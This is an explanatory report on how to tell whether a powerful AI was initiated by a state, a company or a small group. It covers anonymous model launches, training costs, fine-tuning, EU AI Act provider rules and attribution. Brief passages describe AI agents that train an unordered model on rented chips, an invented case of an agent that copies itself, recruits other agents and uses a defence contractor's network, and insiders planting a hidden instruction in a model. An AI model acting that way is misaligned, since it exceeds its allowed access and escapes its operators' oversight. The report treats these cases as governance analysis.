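# Telling whether a powerful AI was built by a state, a company or a small group, and why it matters for governance

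## How powerful AI is built, and by whom

Companies build most of the powerful artificial intelligence in use today. States, universities and groups of volunteers also build AI models, and outsiders cannot always tell from a finished system what kind of actor made it. The question of origin covers who initiated a system's development, how outsiders could find out, and what governments, firms and users should do with the answer.

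A mild version of the question arose on 20 August 2026, when a model named Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, an online marketplace through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. It accepted text, images and video, could carry on long software projects, and was free to use. OpenRouter's listing page, *Ox Alpha* (2026), described the maker only as an outside provider that preferred to stay anonymous. Some users suspected a Chinese company, according to The Straits Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* (2026), while others thought of Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. Programmers compared its error messages and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, with those of known models, and most leaned towards Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI. On 26 August Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha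 was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash. By then the model had processed about 23 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), and News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) described its launch as the biggest in the marketplace's history.

Ox Alpha's maker stayed anonymous for six days, then chose to reveal itself. Chinese developers in particular now often launch models this way. The technology outlet 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), traced several earlier examples: Pony Alpha in February came from Z.ai, Hunter Alpha in March from the phone maker Xiaomi, Elephant Alpha in April from Ant Group, and a video model, HappyHorse, from Alibaba. The anonymity mattered to Ox Alpha's users because the unnamed provider kept every prompt. Constantin (2026) observed in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that nobody knew whose servers the model ran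 on.

Origin could matter in other ways. Some laws put duties only on developers above a certain size, so a regulator has to know who developed a model. Governments that restrict the sale of advanced chips, as the United States does towards China, need to know who is buying them and what the buyer is building. Someone injured by an AI system needs to know whom to sue. If an unknown system started breaking into computer networks, the sensible response might depend on whether a foreign military or a student was behind it.

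### From data to a working agent

A large model is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time.

Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and, for some models, images and video; Z.ai used 30 trillion tokens. The network predicts the next token, a program measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the developer has a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training addresses this. The developer first trains the base model on examples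 of good answers, which people write or other models generate. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic test or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely.

All this work produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so a theft or leak can permanently end the developer's control over who uses the model.

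Running a trained model is called inference. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes (a web search, a change to a file, a payment), returns the result, and repeats until the task is done or the money runs out. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) distinguish the model (the trained network) from the system (one or more models and the software that sets them to a task). They call the entity that creates the model the developer. A different firm may write the agent's software, and the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent its task, may have no contact with either.

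### What each stage costs

A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used to train it. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, partly because lawmakers have used it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing and spending, estimates that the first model to pass it was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. It expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if current trends continue. The count includes only models that their makers announced and whose compute outsiders can estimate, so it would miss a secret training run.

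FLOP convert into money by a simple formula, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H800, the chip that Denain and Wu assume, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, meaning that the chip reaches a quarter of its peak speed in practice, and $2 per chip-hour, a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. With 100,000 chips, it would finish in under seven weeks. Across the range of pretraining speeds and prices that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same run costs between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of operations costs more.

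A developer spends less on the final training run than on the work before it, which includes experiments at several scales, synthetic training data, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu could quantify this for three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, because those two had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
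|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, because a company that already knows which ideas work can skip much of the exploration. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. With three companies and wide error margins, there is little evidence that catching up is cheap, though the gap between the first row and the other two is clear.

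Spending by the leading developers has since risen far beyond those figures. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating costs, and has commitments of $518 billion for coming years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also puts the up-front cost of a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at $38 billion.

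Skilled staff are expensive, but AI companies spend more on computing. Computing took between 57% and 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI figures reprinted by the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also have few employees for their revenue. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest firms. With yearly revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, that implies workforces in the thousands.

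Inference is a running expense that grows with use. GLM-5.3-Flash now sells at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 23 trillion tokens of the Ox Alpha test would have cost between $1.7 million and $5.8 million. If the prices are close to Z.ai's own costs, a week of anonymous free service on a world scale was a modest marketing expense for a company that spent 3.18 billion yuan (around $440 million) on research in 2025. The hardware was harder to obtain. OpenCode, a programming tool that also offered the model, reported that the provider could handle up to 100 trillion tokens a day, and Z.ai served all of the test's traffic on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

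### Building on someone else's model

Few actors start from random weights, because they can build on work that others have paid for. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, for example. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, and Casper and his co-authors note that modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially change its abilities.

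Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, only an ordinary paid account. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude in this way, and Denain and Wu treat the accusation as consistent with MiniMax's unusually high share of spending on final runs. A company can also distill its own models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million to train, which many readers took for the price of a first-rate model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

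Fine-tuning a model on one's own machines requires its weights, and many developers now publish them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes such models as ones that anyone can download, run and build on. Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on Hugging Face, a public library of models, under a licence that lets others modify them and use them in products. Developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and the full training recipe. They cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

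Borrowed work of this kind makes training compute a poor clue to who is behind a system. If five people download an open-weight model that cost its developer $30 million to train, and spend $20,000 fine-tuning it to find software flaws, they have a strong system, but their accounts show almost none of the money that went into it. Casper and colleagues would leave the $30 million out of the group's count, partly because the real costs behind open models are often impossible to trace, and partly because anyone can easily reach the level of capability that a free model provides. That is reasonable for bookkeeping, but this level is now high. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a larger relative of Ox Alpha, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

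### The developers of December 2026

At the end of 2025, five American laboratories had the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence laboratory, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Epoch AI gave OpenAI a narrow and uncertain lead and reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the institute's capabilities index in November 2026. Neither company publishes the weights of its best models. Epoch AI estimated that the five laboratories used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Cloud companies hold much of the rest and rent it out.

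China's strongest developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, mostly publish their models' weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion; both sizes are from the investor Tunguz. These companies have much less money and hardware than their American rivals. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, the Chinese companies' best models are only months behind the best closed ones.

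State programmes are harder to describe because the public record is uneven. Companies own most of the world's large AI computing clusters, according to an Epoch AI study of 500 clusters summarised in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Some governments train models publicly. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, has released its Falcon models since 2023, and Switzerland's two federal universities released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in 2025. Neither competes with the leading companies' models. Armed forces and intelligence services may also have unannounced models, which no public count would include. It can also be hard to separate state from company. Z.ai, now a listed firm, began in 2019 with technology from Tsinghua University, a public institution.

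Universities and non-profit institutes also build models, often in partnership with companies, and so do looser groups. EleutherAI, which trained some of the first large open models, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. A single training run at 10^26 FLOP would cost many times the budget of most such groups, so they have a strong reason to start from weights that a richer developer has published.

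Other firms supply all of these developers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and searched news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for organisations linked to them by chips, data, money, staff or contracts. They found about 9,700. Their map is densest around these providers, where the search started, and it lacks private deals. A small team that fine-tuned an open-weight model on rented chips and told nobody would probably not appear on it.

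## What it means to say that an actor initiated an AI

Suppose five people spend $20,000 fine-tuning a foreign company's open-weight model and use it to break into a bank. One newspaper might report that the foreign company built the system, and another that the five people did. Both reports are defensible, because "built" can mean deciding to make a system, paying for it, training it, adapting it or running it. A government has to separate these acts to decide whether to contact a foreign ministry or the police.

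### Six roles

| Role | Who holds it | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | The actor whose decision and resources set the building of the system going | Without whose decision would this system not exist? |
| Funder | The actor whose money pays for the work | Whose refusal to pay would have ended the project? |
| Developer | The actor that trains the model | Who ran the training? |
| Owner | The actor with legal rights over the weights | Who may sell, license or delete them? |
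| Modifier | An actor that changes a model someone else developed | Who trained it further after the developer had finished? |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the system or sets an agent its task | Who could stop this copy today? |

One actor often holds several roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which does research, provides models and runs a chatbot. The roles are split between organisations when one passes orders, money or model weights to another.

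Taken literally, the initiator's test question includes far too many actors. Almost no large model would exist if Nvidia had decided not to make AI chips, but Nvidia didn't initiate all those models. An initiator must decide that a particular system should exist and commit resources to it. A ministry that pays for a specified model meets this condition, but a fund that buys shares in an AI company doesn't. The question also gives the wrong answer when the project would have gone ahead anyway. If a laboratory had already planned a model and a ministry's order only brought it forward by three months, the ministry is a funder and a customer. Plans dated before the order would help show that this was the case.

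Asking who could stop an AI is a weak guide to who initiated it, because the answer changes over time. Before training, the initiator or the funder can cancel the project. During training, the developer and whoever controls the chips can also stop it. Once the developer has published the weights, each operator can shut down its own copy, but nobody can shut down all of them. Asking who gains is an even weaker guide, since rivals, customers and shareholders may all gain from a system they had no part in. An investigator can use motive to decide where to look, but not to identify the initiator.

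### A ministry's order

If a defence ministry orders and pays for a model that sorts intercepted messages, and a private laboratory trains it, the laboratory is the developer and the ministry is the initiator and funder. Under many contracts, the ministry would also be the owner and operator. An outsider who saw only the laboratory's staff, offices and computers would conclude that a company had made the system.

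Anyone who classifies thousands of actors needs rules for such cases. Cen and her co-authors used a language model to label every actor on their map of the AI supply chain, and told it to label a state-owned business as a company if the business acts mainly as a commercial enterprise. The model had to classify the entity named in a document rather than its parent, without using outside knowledge. Ministries and military bodies counted as government, and universities counted as academic even when the state owned them.

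Under these rules the laboratory is a company, and its tie to the ministry would most likely count as "provision", which covers procurement and runs from supplier to customer. The ministry would therefore appear as the laboratory's customer, like any firm that buys software. The scheme has labels for investment, ownership and one-sided dependency, which correspond roughly to the funder, the owner and the modifier, but none for giving the order. This simplification is sensible for a map of commercial ties, but it means that a count of "companies" in the data shows little about how many of them were working to a state's instructions. A manual check of 50 relationships covered names, relationship types and status, but not the labels for kinds of actor.

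The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the person, company or public authority that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if actor A has actor B develop a model on its behalf and A places it on the market, A is the provider (European Commission 2025). A ministry that commissioned a model and then released it would therefore be both its initiator and its provider. If a laboratory developed the model and supplied it to the ministry as a product, the laboratory would be the provider. The same money and machines can lead to either result, depending on who the work was done for and who released the model. If the ministry kept the model to itself, there might be no provider, although the Commission counts some internal uses as placing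 on the market, including those that affect people's rights.

"State-backed" is a poor label because it can mean that a state owns part of a company, that it subsidises the company, or that it ordered a particular system. Each can be true without the others. Z.ai's roots in a public university don't show that the Chinese state initiated GLM-5.3-Flash. That would take evidence that officials decided such a model should be built. A company with no public shareholder can still build a system entirely to a ministry's order. In intermediate cases, a government influences what companies build without choosing any one system, through cheap loans, reserved chips and national plans that call for strong domestic models. "State-owned", "state-funded" and "state-ordered" are clearer terms, and each needs its own evidence. Whether a state is legally responsible for what a company does is a separate question,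 with its own test of control.

Company boundaries cause a similar problem. Cen and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether Google DeepMind should count as its own organization, as part of Google, or as part of Alphabet, Google's parent. They merged the names for their analysis but left them separate in the published data.

### A startup's model on another firm's weights

In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells an AI programming tool, launched a model named Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI of Beijing, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer who posts as Fynn had found the model's identifier by routing the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that records data passing between two others.

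Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gave the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

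According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, using sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this training and then up to 256,000. Next, it trained the model briefly on selected coding tasks before using reinforcement learning to train it as a coding agent. To test whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor repeated the process at three scales on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family and found that the benefit carried over into reinforcement learning. This is fair evidence that Cursor did more than rename a downloaded model, but it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's skill was already in Kimi.

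Moonshot initiated and developed Kimi K2.5. Cursor modified it, and in doing so initiated and developed Composer 2. Cursor depended on Moonshot's work, but it could have started from another open model, whereas without Cursor's decision there would be no Composer 2. Both "a Chinese model" and "an American model" are therefore incomplete descriptions. Initiation belongs to a particular system, and a system's ancestors can each have a different initiator. (Tests that detect such ancestry from a model's weights or answers are a separate subject.)

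SpaceX came to own Composer 2 without having initiated it. In April, after the launch, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Cursor was to train future models on SpaceX hardware. SpaceX later bought Cursor and by early December had renamed the tool Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported.

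### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU guidelines contain a numerical rule for cases like Cursor's. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, which is the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. As an indicator of such a change, the European Commission uses compute. If *b* is the training compute of the original model and *m* is the compute that the modifier uses, the line is

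*m* > *b* ÷ 3

As a share of the total, *m* ÷ (*b* + *m*), the threshold is one quarter. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's share of Composer 2 was about three quarters, so *m* was about three times *b*, or nine times the threshold. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, put Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May from the same Kimi checkpoint, which makes *m* more than five times *b*. Robinson's figure is the company's own, and he gave it while explaining why the launch hadn't mentioned Kimi, when a large share for Cursor suited the company. A modifier that hoped to avoid a provider's duties would have an incentive to understate its share.

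The threshold is relative because compute grows with both model size and the amount of training data. Training on the same extra documents takes roughly ten times as much compute for a model ten times larger. A fixed threshold would therefore include minor changes to large models but exclude major changes to small ones.

Modifiers often can't find out *b*, because developers don't have to publish it. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a third of a legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP otherwise. A modifier that exceeds the applicable threshold must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but only for its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the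 heavier duties for such models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines' reading of the Act, and since August 2026 that enforcement has included fines. The FAQ applies the one-third compute threshold more strictly than the guidelines do. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so a modification that uses less compute might still make the modifier a provider if it changes the model a great deal. Under the FAQ, modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third.

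The five bank robbers spent $20,000, less than a thousandth of the $30 million spent on the original model. If compute is roughly proportional to money, they would have had to spend about $10 million to reach the threshold, so they are not providers under the FAQ's wording. They might still be providers under the guidelines' principle if their training greatly increased the model's ability to attack software and they then released it.

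A report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre examines the more direct method of measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed. An assessor could compare the two versions' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. Either comparison would catch a drastic change made with little compute. It is hard to decide how much difference makes a new model, and the report recommends experiments to test how well compute and data predict changes in behaviour. Until someone has done them, the one-third threshold is an administrative choice with a plausible rationale.

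Others have found gaps in the rule. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes by one modifier count together. The guidelines do count a model's training compute cumulatively, which is a reason to add the changes up. The rule is harder to apply to a chain of different firms. If three firms in turn each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive, the last version has more than twice the compute of the first, but none of the three has crossed the rule's threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the uncertainty to the guidelines never clearly defining an AI model, which can make it unclear whether anyone is responsible for a modified one.

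Who modifies a model also matters. When the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, but the same change by an unrelated firm may create a new one. Fine-tuning through a developer's paid service, where the customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the weights, falls between these cases. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may determine whether the result is a new model.

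An actor can become a provider under the EU AI Act without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, and another firm builds the model into a product that it sells there, the second firm is the provider. The Act was amended on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports that it now details how an original provider must help a new one and sets fines for failing to do so. This helps when the role passes from one firm to another, but it doesn't change the conditions under which that happens.

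### Volunteers, insiders and agents

In a volunteer network, hundreds of people may train one model on their own computers. Each machine uses part of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and software combines the results. The project would end if all the volunteers left, but it could continue without any one of them. Applying the test for an initiator to each person separately therefore identifies no one.

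The initiator is usually whoever chose the design, wrote the software and called for volunteers. The volunteers are funders who contribute computing time. The Commission takes a similar view. When a collaborative has many contributors develop a model and then releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though depending on the case it might be the collaborative itself. Some networks have no coordinator and decide by vote. Such a network is the initiator if it has a working way of making decisions. Otherwise, one can name only the people who started it.

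Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership, which is meant to stop companies from splitting a project among them to stay below a legal threshold. The definition doesn't cover volunteers with no contract, and they leave crowdsourced training to more detailed standards. Volunteer networks may also be missing from Cen and colleagues' network analysis of the supply chain, which excludes individuals and any organisation with fewer than three recorded relationships.

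The definition of an initiator is hard to apply to insiders because it requires both a decision and resources. If three engineers secretly use their employer's chips at night to train a trading model for themselves, they made the decision, but the company owns the resources. The company could have stopped them had it known, and it gains nothing from the model. Here the decision should count for more. The engineers controlled the chips in practice, though they had no right to them, and the company did not initiate the model, just as the owner of a stolen car does not initiate the getaway. The company may still be answerable for what followed because of its poor security.

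It is harder to tell whether a company or an insider initiated an AI when the insider is senior. A company acts through its officers, so a chief executive's order to start a secret project looks like the company's own. One test is whether the people entitled to approve such a project knew of it and agreed. If the board never heard of it and the executive had disguised the costs, the initiators are the executive and any accomplices. Insiders might instead add a hidden instruction to the company's planned model during its later training. In that case the company initiated and developed the model, and the insiders are modifiers.

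When AI agents do most of the work of building their successor, the initiator is easier to identify than one might expect, as long as a person gave them the task. A laboratory that tells its agents to design, train and test the next model is the initiator, because it made the decision and supplied the chips. The agents' share of the work doesn't change that, just as a contractor who lays every brick of a house isn't the one who initiated it.

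It is hard to say who initiated an AI when nobody asked for it to be built. Suppose a company asks AI agents to cut the cost of its customer service, and they conclude that the best way is to train a new model, so they rent the chips and do it. The company decided to run the agents, but no person decided that the new model should exist. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that such gaps will be common, because agents pursue tasks as they understand them and make many choices that no human reviews. The paper separates "thin" identity, which ties each act of an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI agent as a lasting actor with goals of its own. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, have held that the law's only key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. On Balkin's view, the company is the initiator because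 it set the agents running. *How to Count AIs* argues that human liability will sometimes be too weak a control, and that the law should also act on AIs directly.

The "A-corp" is a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power and make contracts, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate that identifies it. An A-corp that decided to train a successor and paid for it would meet both parts of the definition of initiator. Its certificate would lead to its human owners, but the initiator would be the A-corp itself, because owning a company is different from deciding what it builds. No such entity exists in law. For now, a finding about a model that AI agents built on their own initiative should name the operator who started them and state that nobody ordered the model.

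### Where an attribution can stop

Attribution, a reasoned finding that traces a system or an act to an actor, can stop at four levels.

- **Model:** which trained model produced the act, and from which earlier models it descends.
- **Operator:** who ran it or set the agent its task.
- **Organisation:** on whose behalf the operator was working, if anyone's.
- **Sponsor:** who ordered, paid for or directed the organisation's work.

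Arbel and colleagues invent a case, set in 2030, in which an AI agent can't be traced to its operator. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. One of the routes was approved by an AI agent that identified itself as a Claude model with a particular build number, and nobody claims to have run that agent. Any program can give that name, and even if it is true, it identifies only the model, not the operator. Arbel and colleagues compare what is missing to the rules that require banks to know their customers, which tie each transaction to a person.

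Each step up, from model to operator to organisation to sponsor, needs its own evidence. Knowing the model doesn't identify the operator when anyone can download the weights, so a break-in by a descendant of Kimi K2.5 could be the work of someone in Beijing, Boston or Lagos. Knowing the operator doesn't show which organisation is responsible, since an employee may be working for the employer or, like the three engineers, against it. Even when the organisation is known, the sponsor may not be, because a state-owned company may be following an order or its own commercial interest.

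Confidence falls with each step from the model to the sponsor. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure of the model, 90% sure of the operator if the model is right, and so on through four steps up to the sponsor. The chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Direct evidence about a higher level can increase confidence. For example, a leaked contract might reveal the sponsor before anyone has identified the model.

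Who made a model and who is behind a particular use of it are separate questions. If a thief used Composer 2 to write malicious software, Moonshot, Cursor and later SpaceX would all be part of the model's history, but they might have had nothing to do with the theft. An investigator might then report: "Composer 2, which Cursor developed from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5; operator unknown; no evidence yet of an organisation or a sponsor."

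## Large and small actors, and how closely size follows power

After investigators trace a system to an organisation or sponsor, they still have to judge how much that actor can do. Here, a large actor is a state, or a company with resources on the scale of the leading AI developers. A small actor is an individual, informal group, small firm or academic team without such resources. These resources can be chips, money, people or influence, and an actor may have plenty of one and little of another.

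### Six measures of size

Training compute is a fairly good guide to ability among models trained in the same year by similar methods, but a poor one across years, because developers keep getting more out of the same number of operations. Spending also covers failed experiments, salaries and unreleased models, so it shows how many attempts an actor can afford. Revenue shows whether the actor could carry on without a backer. The number of staff limits how many projects an actor can run at once, and it affects secrecy, since a team of five has fewer people who might talk than a company of thousands. Legal form (ministry, university, charity, company, or no formal body at all) helps determine who may order the actor to stop.

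The sixth measure is power over others, which has no unit. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) narrow this to the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. A state can withhold chips, electricity or permission to operate. A company can refuse to disclose how its models work, threaten to move abroad, or become so useful that a government can't easily do without it. The narrower definition leaves out all other actors, such as criminal gangs, which Weber's would include.

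The table applies the six measures to four actors. The hobbyists are the five people from the earlier example, who spent $20,000 fine-tuning a $30 million model. Their compute is calculated with the earlier cost formula, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The compute figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which collected them from Epoch AI's estimates and DeepSeek's own report. The figures are from different years, so only the large gaps mean much.

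| Measure | State laboratory | OpenAI | DeepSeek, early 2025 | Five hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Varies; secret runs appear in no public count | about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | about 10^22 FLOP, added to a model that took about 10^25 |
| Spending | A public budget, sometimes a secret one | $5 billion on research compute in 2024 | under $6 million on V3's final run, and more on the work before it | $20,000 |
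| Revenue | Little or none | Tens of billions of dollars a year by 2026 | Small | None |
| Staff | Varies; contractors may outnumber employees | Thousands | Low hundreds | Five |
| Legal form | Part of a government | Company | Private company | None |
| Power over others | Law, police and army, through the state | Customers and governments that rely on its products | Brief but strong influence on markets and rivals | Can do damage, but can't give orders |

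The state laboratory has no more revenue than the five hobbyists, since neither sells anything, but it has the most power over others because its government can pass laws, seize chips and arrest people. Even a poor state therefore counts as a large actor. The interior ministry of a small country might also spend only $20,000 on fine-tuning, but it would use the result with legal authority over a whole population, and no foreign police force could simply arrest its officials.

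Comparisons between companies and states are often misleading because they mix units. Singh and Reuel observe that some technology companies have valuations above the yearly output of many small countries. A valuation is the price of the whole company, while yearly output is a flow of income, so the comparison makes the companies look stronger than they are. Their argument about dependence is better supported. Singapore's technology industry produced 17.7% of the country's output in 2024, and they argue that its economy now depends closely on the decisions of a few global firms. That figure covers all of information technology, not just AI.

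Legal forms can't be ranked from small to large. Z.ai changed from a private company to a listed one in January 2026, but the change did not itself make its models stronger. It can also be hard to decide whose resources to count. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, backed DeepSeek, so anyone who looked only at DeepSeek's own revenue would have underestimated how long it could last.

### What DeepSeek spent

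DeepSeek is the usual example of a small company that caught up with much larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained with less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from July of that year. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, combined four benchmarks into one score and gave V3 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first model of that kind. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, the DeepSeek app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the top app in Apple's iOS store, and Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20% within days. The price fell because investors changed their minds about how many chips the industry would need, not because DeepSeek compelled anyone to do anything.

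DeepSeek's famous figure of less than $6 million for V3 is plausible for the final training run, which is all it covers. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP take about 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.3 million. At slightly over 30% utilisation, the cost falls to $6 million. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of all spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research computing cost between $25 million and $60 million, before salaries. That is about one hundredth of OpenAI's budget for 2024, but over a thousand times what the five hobbyists spent.

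### Two surveys of AGI projects

Before AI companies had large revenues, outsiders had little besides staff by which to compare projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to list every project in the world that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 projects, most of them at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 in 37 countries.

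Both surveys used only public information. For the second, the researchers searched conference proceedings, a specialist journal, the business database Crunchbase and the code library GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. They counted a project as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, in the previous three years. They recorded each project's type of institution, country, military connections, stated goals, attention to safety, size, and whether it published its code. They worked mainly in English and regarded their count of 72 as a minimum. They separately listed many projects that claimed an interest in AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

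The number of projects barely grew between the two surveys, from 70 in 2017 to 72 in 2020. The 2017 figure is a recount by Fitzgerald and colleagues, who applied the wider search methods of 2020 and found 25 more projects than Baum had. Of the 70 projects, 57 were still active in 2020. About half of the 72 belonged to private companies, and universities came second. Almost half were American and five were Chinese. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and no government ran a large project. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, though their public evidence could not rule out a secret programme.

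The largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues used staff numbers as a stand-in for each project's capacity to build AGI, because projects seldom disclose the talent, money, computing power and management that this capacity depends on. They warned that the measure might mislead, and it did. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, but only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build some of the world's strongest AI models.

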